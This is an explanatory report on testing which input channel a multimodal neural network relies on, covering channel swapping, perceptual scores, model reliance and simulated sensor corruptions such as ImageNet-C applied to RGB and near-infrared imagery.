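# Testing which input channel a neural network relies on by corrupting one channel at a time

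## What does it mean for a network to rely on an input channel?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives correct answers on a collection of examples. Many networks take more than one kind of input. A driving system may combine camera pictures with LiDAR points (distances measured by a laser scanner), and a mapping system may combine photographs from orbit with radar. People who build or use such a network often want to know which inputs it depends on. A simple way to find out is to corrupt one input, leave the others alone, and see how much worse the answers get.

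In this report, an input channel is the part of the input that comes from one sensor or one group of bands. A whole colour photograph therefore counts as one channel, although in image processing "channel" usually means a single band, and a colour photograph has three.

A satellite image can have two channels, an ordinary colour image with red, green and blue bands (RGB) and a near-infrared image (NIR), which records light just beyond the red end of the visible range. NASA Earth Observatory's *Observing in Infrared* puts near-infrared between 700 and 1,100 nanometres and describes its uses. Water absorbs it, so shorelines and wet ground stand out dark. It can penetrate haze, which helps with smoky scenes. Plants reflect it strongly, healthy plants more than stressed ones. The explainer *Normalized Difference Vegetation Index (NDVI)* attributes this to the leaf's cell structure, which reflects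 near-infrared, while chlorophyll absorbs visible light for photosynthesis. So a lawn and a green-painted tennis court may look much alike in RGB and quite different in NIR. A network with both channels could separate lawns from courts by texture in RGB, by brightness in NIR, or by some mix of both, and we could not tell which from its answers on ordinary images.

### Why anyone asks

One input channel can fail while the others still work. Most of the detectors for one band of MODIS, an imaging instrument on the Aqua satellite, do not work, according to NASA MCST's *Time-dependent List of Non-Functional or Noisy Detector*. For years the processing software filled the dead pixels with values interpolated from neighbouring good detectors, and people who used the data often mistook those values for real measurements. A network can therefore receive a damaged channel that looks normal.

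Sometimes a whole sensor drops out. The failure of the radar satellite Sentinel-1B left gaps in global coverage from December 2021 until a replacement entered service in early 2025, according to *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026). Weather can also affect just one channel, since clouds block optical images. *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (2024) notes that engineers add sensors to improve accuracy, but each one also adds another chance of technical trouble and missing data.

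An attacker may also be able to reach only one input. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) made the most harmful change they could, within a small limit, to one of three inputs. The altered input could outweigh the two clean ones.

The running example comes from *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, by Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023). They give sensor trouble as one reason for the study, using the example of a vehicle with a colour camera and a thermal camera side by side. Their own images came from single sensors that record eight bands at once, so a fault in NIR alone is less natural there, though the MODIS case shows that one band of an instrument can fail while the others keep working.

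### Tasks, scores and ways of joining channels

Godfrey and colleagues trained networks for two tasks, classification and segmentation. A classification network gives one label to a whole image. Theirs sorted pictures of single aircraft into five roles, such as large civil transport or military fighter. Classification is usually scored by accuracy, the share of test images that get the right label. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and theirs used the labels ground, foliage, building, water and elevated roadway.

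Researchers usually score segmentation by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, because a network can get a high share of pixels right while missing small things. Suppose that 80 of the 10,000 pixels in a tile are water. A network that never marks water can still get 99.2% of the pixels right, but its IoU for water is zero. If a network marks 100 pixels as water, and 60 of them are among the 80 true ones, the overlap is 60, the combined area is 120, and the IoU is 0.5. Mean IoU is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

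Whether a network appears to rely on a channel can depend on the metric. *MEOX* (2026) tested a compact network for satellite data, which takes one optical and two radar streams, by removing whole streams without retraining. Removing one of the radar streams raised mean IoU slightly, to 31.82%, the highest in the test, but lowered pixel accuracy from 61.54% to 59.61%.

How a network joins its channels also matters. Early fusion stacks them into one input, such as a four-band image made from RGB and NIR. A single network processes this input from the first layer, so every later computation can mix the channels. Late fusion gives each channel its own branch and joins the results shortly before the output. In the late-fusion classifiers of Godfrey and colleagues, each branch reduces its image to 512 numbers, and a small final network turns the combined 1,024 numbers into a label.

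Other authors may also use "late" for a more extreme arrangement, in which parallel models each produce their own probabilities and the system averages them. *A Comparative Assessment of Multi-view fusion learning for Crop Classification* (2023) calls this decision-level fusion. Averaging leaves no stage at which a detail in one image can change the meaning of a detail in the other, whereas the late fusion of Godfrey and colleagues has a short one.

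### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Does the network depend on NIR?" can mean at least four different things.

A network's reliance on NIR can mean how far its performance falls when someone corrupts the NIR input after training and leaves RGB intact. Reliance in this sense describes the network's behaviour, so measuring it takes only inputs, outputs and the correct answers. The correct answers are needed to tell whether the output got worse or only changed. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a separate family of methods that can detect only change, because they use a model's predictions without comparing them with the correct answers.

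It can also mean how much information NIR carries about the answer. This is a question about the data, and one could ask it before any network existed. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that one may have to choose between explaining the model and explaining the data, and that the right choice depends on the application. Of their two cases, explaining the model worked better for credit risk, and explaining the data worked better for biological discovery, where a biologist who wants to know which genes matter has little use for the details of one particular model.

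Someone may instead want to know how well a network would do if it had never had NIR, which requires training a new network without it. Statisticians call this procedure leave-one-covariate-out. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for such measurements, pairs it with the inverse procedure of training a model on a single feature and comparing it with a model that has no features. Retraining takes more computation than corrupting an input. It also compares two networks, the old and the new, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the channel.

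The remaining question is whether, and how, the network uses information from NIR internally to compute its output. Good performance can't answer this, because even a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset need not have learned the rule that generated the labels, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out. *AttributionLab* uses networks designed by hand so that what they compute is known for certain. *MEOX* provides limited evidence from inside a trained network. When *MEOX* blanked patches of the optical stream without flagging them as missing, the part of the network that joins the streams still gave the optical stream about 28% of the weight, so patches with no information about the ground still contributed to the result.

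An invented example shows how much the answers to this question can differ. Half of a set of tiles show lawns and half show green tennis courts. Either channel alone is enough to tell them apart, RGB by texture and NIR by brightness. Three networks all label every tile correctly. Network A uses only RGB, and Network B uses only NIR. Network C scores each channel +1 for lawn and −1 for court, doubles the RGB score, and adds the two. Suppose we then replace each tile's NIR image with that of another tile chosen at random, which will be of the wrong kind about half the time.

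| Network | Fall in accuracy when NIR is replaced | Accuracy possible from NIR alone | Accuracy of a new network without NIR | Does NIR enter the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 100% | 100% | no |
| B | about 50 points | 100% | 100% | yes |
| C | none | 100% | 100% | yes |

In network C, a false NIR vote shrinks the total from 3 to 1, or from −3 to −1, but never changes its sign, so the label stays correct even though NIR contributes to the total. Networks A and C therefore show the same fall in accuracy, although they differ internally. Network B's accuracy falls to chance, but retraining it without NIR would not make it less accurate. The two middle columns are the same for all three networks because they describe the tiles, not the networks.

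Real data can come close to this. Besides their fused classifiers, Godfrey and colleagues trained some on RGB alone and others on NIR alone, and every model's accuracy was between 91.8% and 92.5%. Leaving out either channel during training lowered accuracy by less than one point. That result alone doesn't show how far a fused network's accuracy would fall if one channel were corrupted after training.

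### From permutation importance to model reliance

By 1997, researchers were adding noise to the inputs of neural networks to see which inputs mattered. Most later work builds on a version that Breiman proposed in *Random Forests* (2001) for a different kind of model. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that decide by vote, each grown on a random sample of the training data. Every tree leaves some examples unused, and these "out-of-bag" examples can serve as its test set. Breiman randomly shuffled one variable's values among the out-of-bag examples, ran the examples through the trees again, and counted the votes. He measured the variable's importance as the percentage increase in errors.

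Shuffling has an advantage over adding arbitrary noise or setting everything to zero because the variable keeps the same set of values and loses only its connection with the answer and the other variables.

Breiman's examples show that measuring reliance and retraining can give different answers. In a dataset on diabetes, variable 2 looked by far the most important under shuffling, followed by variable 8. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all variables. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6, which had ranked lower, reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. He noted that if two variables are identical, a forest will use both about equally and shuffling either one will do the same damage, although the second adds nothing once a model has the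 first. In records of 435 members of Congress and their votes on 16 issues, one vote was both important under shuffling and nearly sufficient on its own. Shuffling it tripled the error in predicting party, and a forest trained only on that vote did about as well as one trained on all 16.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, took the idea out of the forest and defined it for any prediction model. They call the measure model reliance, and prefer that name to "importance" because it makes clear that the subject is the model. Split the inputs into the part of interest, X₁, and the rest, X₂, and let Y be the right answer. A loss function L gives a number for how wrong the model f is on an example. Draw two examples, a and b, independently. Model reliance is then

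MR(f) = E[L(f; Y⁽ᵇ⁾, X₁⁽ᵃ⁾, X₂⁽ᵇ⁾)] / E[L(f; Y, X₁, X₂)]

where E stands for the average over the population. The denominator is the ordinary loss. The numerator is the loss when the answer and the rest of the input come from example b and the part of interest comes from the unrelated example a. A value of 1 means that scrambling X₁ makes no difference to the loss, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. Values below 1 can occur, for instance when a model treats X₁ as a sign of one answer and it is really a sign of the opposite, but such a model is usually a poor one.

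Fisher and colleagues estimate the numerator from a test set of n examples by averaging over all n(n − 1) mismatched pairs, whereas Breiman used a single random shuffle. For large test sets, they offer an estimate that takes less computation, which splits the set in half and swaps X₁ between the halves.

They also allow switched loss minus ordinary loss in place of the ratio. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, write Breiman's measure as a difference too. The two versions can rank networks differently. Suppose that scrambling NIR raises one classifier's error from 8% to 16% and another's from 2% to 10%. The difference is eight points for both, but the ratio is 2 for the first and 5 for the second. The ratio is undefined for networks A, B and C above, which make no errors before scrambling, so only the difference works for them.

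Model reliance is a property of one trained model, and Fisher and colleagues stress that another model with nearly the same accuracy may rely on quite different inputs. In the definition, X₁ can be a single number or a group of variables, such as every pixel of a near-infrared image. The perceptual score that Godfrey and colleagues use applies the same exchange to whole channels, with accuracy or IoU in place of the loss.

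## How does swapping one channel between examples give a reliance score?

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (*Perceptual Score*, 2021) turned this swap into a routine test for networks with several input channels. They wanted a number that researchers could report alongside accuracy, because a network can score well on a task about images while getting most of its answers from the accompanying text. Their channels, which they call modalities, were photographs, questions, captions, video and sound. The procedure is the same for the bands of a satellite image.

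### The procedure

To score the NIR channel of a trained classifier that takes RGB and NIR:

1. Run the network on the intact test set and record its accuracy.
2. Give every test example the NIR image of a randomly chosen example. Leave its RGB image and its correct label alone.
3. Run the same network on the altered test set, without retraining, and record the accuracy again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random choices and average the results.
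5. Subtract this average from the original accuracy and divide by a normalising constant, Z.

As a formula:

P(NIR) = [Acc(intact) − Acc(NIR swapped)] / Z

The label always stays with the unswapped channel. To score reliance on RGB, one swaps the RGB images between examples and keeps each NIR image with its label.

Papers differ slightly in how they make the random choice in step 2. Gat and colleagues draw the donor from the whole test set, so an example occasionally receives its own image. Fisher and colleagues exclude these pairs because they bias the estimate. With N test examples, each draws itself once in N times on average, which makes the measured fall too small by a fraction 1/N. That is 10% for ten examples but only 0.05% for two thousand, so the bias is tiny for any test set of normal size. Godfrey and colleagues shuffle the whole column of NIR images, so that each image appears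 exactly once, and average over about ten shuffles.

Gat and colleagues used five swaps per example in most of their experiments, then repeated the whole measurement five times and reported the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation captures only the variation from choosing donors at random, not the uncertainty from a limited test set or the differences between trained networks.

One could also blank the channel or add noise to it, but Gat and colleagues prefer swapping because it has no settings to choose, so two laboratories that test the same network should get the same score. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, add that a network may respond unpredictably to a blank image, which is unlike the images it was trained on. Swapping avoids blank images, but it can still pair two images that no sensor would record together.

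The procedure also gives a score for each example. If the network is right with the example's own NIR image and wrong with every donor's, the score is 1. If the donors make no difference, the score is 0. If the network does better with a donor's image than with the example's own, the score is negative. The average of these scores over the test set is the unnormalised fall in accuracy. The individual scores can help find groups of examples on which a channel hardly matters.

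### A worked example

In visual question answering, a network receives a photograph and a question about it, such as how many dogs there are, and picks an answer from a fixed list. Gat and colleagues tested networks including LXMERT, which had first been trained on a large number of images paired with text. On the VQAv2 dataset, LXMERT answered 68.97% of the questions correctly. Swapping in photographs from other examples lowered its accuracy to 36.46%, a drop of 32.51 points, and swapping in questions from other examples lowered it to 27.41%, a drop of 41.56 points.

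Always giving the most common answer would have scored 31.42%. LXMERT scored lower when given the wrong questions, presumably because a question about colour gets an answer like "blue", which cannot be right if the original question was yes/no.

Gat and colleagues propose two values for Z. The first is the network's own accuracy, which they call model normalisation. It gives 32.51 / 68.97 = 47.1% for the image and 41.56 / 68.97 = 60.3% for the question, so swapping the images reduced LXMERT's correct answers by a net 47%. The second is 1 minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, which they call task normalisation. This is the largest improvement any network could make over that guess. Here it is 100 − 31.42 = 68.58 points, which gives scores of 47.4% for the image and 60.6% for the question.

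The two sets of scores almost agree, but only because LXMERT's accuracy happens to be close to 68.58%. They no longer agree when the questions are split by type. Swapping the images lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 85.30% to 64.58% on yes/no questions, and from 60.86% to 16.81% on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers.

| LXMERT's image score | Yes/no questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
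| Fall in accuracy | 20.7 points | 44.1 points |
| Divided by its own accuracy | 24.3% | 72.4% |
| Divided by the room above guessing | 41.0% | 45.6% |

LXMERT relies on the image three times as much for the other questions as for yes/no questions under model normalisation, but the difference is small under task normalisation. The two results differ because guessing gets about half of the yes/no questions right and only 3.5% of the others, so accuracy on yes/no questions has much less room to fall. Gat and colleagues interpret the low yes/no scores to mean that the models mostly ignore the image for those questions. That doesn't fit well with LXMERT's task-normalised score of 41%, although LMH, another of the models, does score low (19%).

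### What each normaliser does

Model normalisation divides a network's fall in accuracy by its original accuracy, which is meant to correct for the fact that a better network has more accuracy to lose. Suppose guessing scores 50%, and swapping NIR lowers one classifier from 90% to 50% and another from 60% to 50%. Both lose their entire gain over guessing, but their falls of 40 and 10 points become normalised scores of 44% and 17%, so the better classifier still scores much higher. Only dividing by the gain over guessing would fully correct for this, giving 100% for both, but that score becomes unstable for a network that barely beats guessing.

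A model-normalised score also can't reach 100% unless swapping leaves no correct answers. In the lawns and tennis courts example, Network B relies only on NIR, and swapping that channel reduces its accuracy from 100% to 50%. This gives it a model-normalised score of only 50%, but a task-normalised score of 100%.

A task-normalised score can exceed 100% when the swapped accuracy is further below the guessing baseline than the intact accuracy is below 100%. Gat and colleagues mention this possibility and write that it did not occur in their experiments, but their figures contain a case. A model called CSS answered 83.11% of the yes/no questions in the VQA-CP dataset correctly, and 43.84% when the questions were swapped. The guessing baseline was 64.46%, so the score is 39.27 / 35.54, or about 110%, but the published table lists it as 100.

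Godfrey and colleagues describe the second normaliser differently, with the accuracy of majority voting in the denominator instead of 1 minus that accuracy. The two are equal for a task with two equally common classes, but for LXMERT, dividing by the majority accuracy of 31.42 would give an image score of 103% instead of 47%. Gat and colleagues seem to have made the same mistake in their tables for synthetic data, where the printed scores match division by the majority accuracy and sometimes exceed 100.

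The mistake matters little for Godfrey and colleagues' question. Each version of the constant has the same value for every network on a given task, so neither can change which of two networks has the higher NIR score, or whether a network's RGB score is higher than its NIR score. They reported results with both kinds of normalisation and found that the choice did not alter their conclusions. The mistake would matter for comparing scores across tasks, which is the purpose of task normalisation.

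Both normalisers give different results from the ratio that Fisher and colleagues define. When one classifier's error rose from 8% to 16% and another's from 2% to 10%, that ratio made the second look far more reliant. Their model-normalised perceptual scores are 8 / 92 = 8.7% and 8 / 98 = 8.2%, which make the first look slightly more reliant. Readers therefore need the raw accuracies as well as the score.

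### What the score showed in models from 2018 to 2020

The networks in these experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and newer ones have long since overtaken them. The results are still useful examples of how to read the score and how easy it is to misread.

VQA-CP is a version of the visual question answering data in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. A network that learns to answer "2" to every "how many" question should therefore do badly on the test set. CSS had the best accuracy on VQA-CP at the time. The table below gives the model-normalised scores for CSS and two competitors, RMFE and LMH, calculated from the raw accuracies.

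| Model | Accuracy | With swapped images | With swapped questions | Image score | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | 57.89% | 36.46% | 7.93% | 37.0% | 86.3% |
| RMFE | 54.20% | 29.91% | 7.65% | 44.8% | 85.9% |
| LMH | 52.23% | 27.14% | 7.13% | 48.0% | 86.3% |

The published question scores are 86.30% for CSS, 55.91% for RMFE and 54.08% for LMH, but these do not follow from the accuracies printed beside them. Gat and colleagues took the high CSS score as a sign that the model was using the question as a shortcut. When the ratios are recalculated from the printed accuracies, the three models rely on the question equally. CSS still has the lowest image score, and it hardly needed the image on yes/no questions, since swapping the images only lowered its accuracy from 83.11% to 82.52%.

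To find the reason, Gat and colleagues looked at the scores of single examples. They found several question openings, such as "is a", for which the image made little difference. The answer to "is a" questions was always yes in the ordinary training set and always no in the test set. CSS adds training examples in which it has masked important objects in the image or important words in the question, and gives them different answers. With these additions, the training answers to "is a" questions were half yes and half no, and CSS answered no 99% of the time. LMH, trained on the ordinary set, answered no 63% of the time.

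This suggested that CSS's lead came from the changed mix of answers, not from the masking. In a test of this explanation, LMH was trained on the samples from CSS's training with the images and questions unmodified. Its accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, nearly that of CSS. Identifying the cause required this training experiment because the swap test had only indicated where the problem might be.

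They found a similar shortcut in SocialIQ, a dataset in which a network sees a video, a question about the people in it and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Their best network using all three inputs was right 67.38% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 10.27 points when they swapped the answers, but by only 2.96 when they swapped the videos and 2.19 when they swapped the questions. They then trained a network on the answers alone, and it reached 68.65%, better than the network with all three inputs. Correct answers tended to have a positive tone and incorrect ones a negative tone. An off-the-shelf program that rates the sentiment of a text scored 66.7% without any training on SocialIQ.

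A third task, visual dialog, shows that the choice of performance measure can reverse a comparison between networks. In this task, a network ranks 100 candidate answers to a question about an image. One common measure, MRR, depends on how high the network ranks a single reference answer. Another, NDCG, depends on how high it ranks all the answers that human annotators accepted. Gat and colleagues compared two networks, FGA and LS. By MRR, FGA relied on the question more, with a model-normalised score of 51% against 30% for LS. By NDCG, LS relied on it more, with 63% against 45% for FGA. Swapping the captions had no effect on LS by either measure. Gat and colleagues suggest that the captions repeat information in the other inputs, but LS would get the same score if it had never learned to use the captions.

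The main claim of *Perceptual Score* is that newer and more accurate models tended to use the image less than their predecessors, consistently across datasets. The figures support this on VQA-CP, where image scores fall as accuracy rises, but not elsewhere. On VQAv2, swapping the images lowered accuracy by 28.7 points for BUTD, 30.6 for BAN and 32.5 for LXMERT, and the models' original accuracies rise in the same order. In visual dialog, LS was newer and more accurate than FGA and had a higher image score by both measures. In SocialIQ, the more accurate of the two networks also had the higher video score.

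In the remaining experiment with real data, a network counts the people in a crowd from a photograph and a sound recording of the same scene. The answer is a number, so accuracy in the usual sense doesn't apply. The *Appendix* to *Perceptual Score* instead uses 1 minus the average percentage error. If a network counts 150 people in a crowd of 200, the error is 25% and the score for that scene is 75%.

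The score for sound rises when the photographs are poor, as one would expect. With good photographs the network's accuracy was 77.71%, and swapping the sound lowered it to 73.88%. The baseline was 58.48%, so the task-normalised score for sound is the fall of 3.83 points divided by the 41.52 points between the baseline and 100%, or 9.22%. With poor photographs the published score is 23.91%, but this result contains a misprint. The table gives accuracies of 72.51% and 66.58%, which differ by 5.93 points, but lists the fall as 9.93. If the accuracies are right, the score is 14.3%, which is still higher than with good photographs. The score for the image drops from 83% with good photographs to 66% with poor ones.

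Swapping the good images lowered the network's performance to 43.16%, well below the baseline. Percentage errors have no upper limit, so a network that receives a photograph of a stadium when the correct answer is the number of people in a small room can do much worse than a fixed guess. Part of the high image score may therefore reflect errors caused by misleading images, as well as the loss of useful information.

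### A test with a known answer

None of these experiments can show that the score is right, because nobody knows how much the networks needed each channel. Gat and colleagues therefore also made artificial data, for which they knew the rule that produced the answers.

Each example begins with two random numbers, a and b, each as likely to be negative as positive. The first channel is a fixed list of 2,000 numbers multiplied by a, and the second is a fixed list of 1,000 numbers multiplied by b. The correct answer is 1 if a and b have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Knowing only one sign doesn't help predict the answer, because the other sign is equally likely to match it or differ.

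A third channel carries another random number, c, in the same way. The researchers could make this channel more informative by raising the variance of c from 0 to 1. The published rule for the answer leaves out c, but the results make sense only if c was included, so the answer presumably depended on whether a × b + c is positive.

They trained two kinds of model, a small neural network and logistic regression, on 1,000 examples and tested them on another 1,000. Logistic regression can only add up weighted inputs, so it cannot compute a product. The table shows the fall in percentage points when they swapped each channel, before any normalisation.

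| Model and variance of c | Accuracy | Fall for a | Fall for b | Fall for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 0 | 48.0% | −0.9 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Neural network, 0 | 100% | 49.9 | 50.1 | 0 |
| Linear model, 1 | 81.9% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 31.5 |
| Neural network, 1 | 96.7% | 22.5 | 21.8 | 32.6 |

When c carries no information, the neural network is always right, and swapping either a or b reduces its accuracy to chance. This is expected because a donor's number has the wrong sign half the time, which always flips the answer. The linear model scores near zero on both channels, although together they contain everything needed to answer perfectly. So the score depends on the model, and a channel can score near zero even when it contains information needed for the answer.

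The third row is stronger evidence for this than the first. In the first row, the linear model's accuracy is 48%, which is no better than guessing, so swapping a channel wouldn't lower it even if the channel affected the model's output. In the third row, the linear model has learned to use c and gets 81.9% right. Its accuracy could have fallen a long way, yet swapping a or b barely changes it.

The error bars don't include the chance variation from testing on only 1,000 examples, which moves a guesser's accuracy by about 1.6 points either way. In the first row, the linear model's original 48.0% was probably an unlucky result of this kind, and swapping b brought it back to about 50%. That appears as an improvement of 2.04 points with a standard deviation of 0.3, which would normally count as a clear effect.

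### Why the scores do not add up to the total

In the second row, the neural network's accuracy is 50 points above chance. Swapping either a or b alone lowers it by 50 points, so the two drops add up to 100 points, twice the network's margin over chance.

Each fall in accuracy measures the effect of swapping one channel while leaving the other intact. Since a and b are useful only together, swapping either one removes the whole gain, so adding the two falls counts the same 50 points twice. Swapping both channels at once, each from a different donor, would also lower accuracy by only 50 points, because two random signs still give the right answer half the time.

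The general relation follows from four accuracies: Acc(a, b) with both channels intact, Acc(a) with only a intact, Acc(b) with only b intact, and Acc(none) with both swapped. The fall for a is Acc(a, b) − Acc(b), and the fall for b is Acc(a, b) − Acc(a). The total gain is Acc(a, b) − Acc(none). Subtracting the gain from the sum of the falls leaves

Acc(a, b) − Acc(a) − Acc(b) + Acc(none)

which is 100 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 50 for the neural network. A positive result means that the channels are worth more together than their separate contributions suggest, which is interaction. A negative result means that they partly repeat each other, which is redundancy, and the falls then add up to less than the gain.

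Perceptual scores for different channels can add up to more than the network's accuracy, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. LXMERT's accuracy of 68.97% falls by 32.51 points when the images are swapped and by 41.56 points when the questions are swapped, a total of 74.07. These falls don't mean that LXMERT relied 44% on images and 56% on questions. Most questions about a photograph can't be answered without it, and the photograph alone doesn't tell the network what to answer, so swapping either channel can lose the same correct answer. Researchers who want contributions that add up often use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit.

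Madaan and colleagues adapted the test to newer models that take images and text. They also measured the accuracy with both channels swapped, which Gat and colleagues had not done. This gives a baseline from the models themselves, instead of from the most common answer. They used 23 collections of multiple-choice questions about images, and took the majority vote of three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. They then measured how far accuracy rose above the baseline with only the image or only the question intact. This difference, Acc(a) − Acc(none) in the notation above, is how much accuracy a channel adds by itself, whereas the perceptual score is how much is lost without it.

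POPE, one of the 23 collections, behaves much like the product of a and b. Its questions about the same images include some with the answer yes and some with the answer no, so neither the image nor the question alone is enough to determine the answer. When either one was swapped, the models did no better than chance. Only four of the collections followed this pattern. On MMBench, by contrast, the models beat the baseline by 41 points with the right image and a question from another example.

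## How is realistic damage applied to one sensor at a time?

The swap test removes a channel's connection with the answer in a single step. Real sensors more often fail gradually, as when an image gets noisier, blurrier or hazier. A test can imitate these faults by damaging one channel at several strengths while the other stays clean. Plotting accuracy against the strength of the damage gives a curve, from which an engineer can read how far accuracy would fall for a fault of a given size. Using the curves to compare reliance on two channels is harder, because damage of the same nominal strength may harm one channel more than the other.

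### The ImageNet-C corruptions

The standard set of simulated faults is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption, in four families, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
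| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type has five severities, from barely visible to extreme, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. Where possible, the damage varies at random within a severity, so no two images get the same fog. The images are for testing only, because a network trained on these corruptions would look more robust than it is.

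### From three bands to four

The ImageNet-C code is written for three-band colour images, 224 pixels on a side. Godfrey and colleagues changed it to accept other sizes and a fourth band. They split each four-band image into two three-band images, one with RGB and the other with three copies of NIR, and ran the corruption code on each separately. They tested the model with only RGB damaged, with only NIR damaged, and with both damaged.

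The network takes only one NIR band, so the three damaged copies have to be reduced to one. Godfrey and colleagues do not describe how they do this, and the method could affect the result. If the code adds different noise to each copy, averaging the copies would reduce the noise by a factor of √3, or about 42%, while keeping one copy would leave it at full strength.

When Godfrey and colleagues damaged both channels, they used the same random choices for both if the physical cause would affect them in the same way. Motion blur has the same direction and speed in RGB and NIR because both come from one moving instrument, and snow covers the same parts of the image in both. Shot noise affects every pixel independently, so they drew it separately for each channel.

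Two separate cameras need different rules. *Fusion for Visual-Infrared Person ReID in Real-World Surveillance Using Corrupted Multimodal Data* (Josi, Alehdaghi and colleagues, 2023) studied recognising the same person in pictures from visible and infrared cameras. For cameras mounted side by side, they applied fog, frost, snow or rain to both images at the same severity. Most kinds of blur also affected both images, but the severity was drawn separately for each. Motion blur was always at least as strong in the infrared image, because infrared cameras usually have longer exposures. Noise and JPEG compression were applied to each image independently. They left out brightness changes for the infrared image because the light level in the scene does not affect it.

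These rules only matter when both channels are damaged, since a one-channel test has no damage to share between them. But some one-channel tests create inputs that could never occur in practice. A shaking satellite would blur NIR along with the RGB bands, and snow would also appear in both. Other damage can be limited to one channel. Noise, compression errors and dead pixels can affect a single band, and frost can cover one of two lenses. When a corruption would always affect both channels, the one-channel curve helps show how much the network relies on the damaged channel, but it doesn't predict how the network would perform in real use.

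Some faults affect only one kind of sensor. *Shifting Focus by Reliability* (Shi, Li and He, 2026) tested networks that detect objects in paired colour and thermal images. It applied ten corruptions to the colour images, including rain and overexposure, and nine to the thermal images, including stripe noise, dead pixels and burn marks from the sun. Separate lists are more realistic, but they make it harder to compare the average fall in performance between channels, because each average covers different faults.

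### Snow and haze in near-infrared

The ImageNet-C snow effect whitens the picture and then adds streaks of bright flakes. Godfrey and colleagues applied it to near-infrared (NIR) images unchanged and acknowledged that this was unrealistic, because snow is darker in infrared. Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, from the same laboratory, corrected this in a companion study, *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (2023). They note that fresh snow reflects nearly all visible light but only about 60% of NIR light, so they made the added snow 40% dimmer in the NIR image.

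This correction is approximate because pixel values in these images are not proportional to reflected light. The image preparation applied gamma correction, which brightens dark tones, and then stretched the contrast of each band separately. With the usual gamma formula and the setting of 2.2 used here, a surface that reflects 60% of the light gets about 79% of the pixel value of a perfect reflector before stretching. Cutting pixel values by 40% may therefore make the snow too dark.

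The fog effect in ImageNet-C imitates fog seen from the ground, which rarely appears in satellite images. Smoke and haze do appear in them and look much the same as fog in visible light, so Bishoff and colleagues used the effect to represent smoke and haze. They weakened it in NIR, which passes through haze more easily. All their networks that took NIR did better under the corrected snow and haze than under the originals, as expected, since the correction only reduces the damage to NIR.

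### What swapping, damaging and blanking destroy

A third option is to blank the channel by setting every pixel to one constant value. Each of the three operations removes different information.

| Operation on NIR | What it destroys | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | the match between the NIR image and both the label and the RGB image | a clean, real NIR image, with whatever all NIR images in the dataset have in common |
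| Graded damage | part of the detail, depending on the corruption | the rest of the image and, for most corruptions, its alignment with RGB |
| Blanking | everything in the image, including its normal appearance | one constant value |

If the network relies on a swapped image, the swap is worse than giving it no information, because the image is often evidence for a wrong answer. But a swap can also preserve some information. In the aircraft pictures of Godfrey and colleagues, every image is cropped around one aircraft, so any replacement also shows an aircraft in the middle. If a network uses NIR only to find the aircraft and identifies its type from RGB, swapping the NIR image may reduce its accuracy very little.

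Graded damage can miss reliance completely if it spares the feature that the network uses. In the example of lawns and tennis courts, Network A uses only the texture in RGB, and Network B uses only the brightness of NIR. Heavily blurring RGB removes the texture, so Network A is reduced to guessing and its accuracy falls by 50 points. The same blur on NIR barely changes a tile's average brightness, so Network B still gets every tile right, even though it depends entirely on NIR. Swapping would lower accuracy by 50 points for both networks.

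Some corruptions also move the contents of an image, so the two channels no longer line up. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of misalignment alone by shifting the colour and thermal images relative to each other, with no other damage. An object detector's score fell from 82.8 out of 100 to 61.4 with a shift of four pixels, and to 28.5 with eight. When elastic distortion or camera shake affects only one channel, part of the drop may therefore come from misalignment rather than lost detail.

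Corruptions that move pixels cause a further problem in segmentation. The pixel labels should move too if both channels are warped, but if only NIR is warped, it makes sense to leave the labels alone because RGB still matches them. Godfrey and colleagues left the labels unchanged in all cases and found, oddly, that scores rose with the severity of elastic distortion.

Blanking has no severity levels, but it does require choosing a pixel value. An all-black NIR image is a poor stand-in for missing data because water also looks black in near-infrared, so a network may detect water. A mid-grey image could also resemble something else. The effect of blanking also depends on whether the network was trained with blank images, as most are not. Josi and colleagues replaced one of the two images with a blank during training, with a default probability of one in eight, so that their networks would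 learn to ignore it.

### Why equal severity is not equal damage

A severity number is only a label for a setting in the code. In AVID-C, a set of corruptions for paired colour and infrared video, the five severities of Gaussian noise have standard deviations of 5, 10, 18, 28 and 40 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so severity 5 is eight times as strong as severity 1. Even identical noise may hide more information in one channel than in another.

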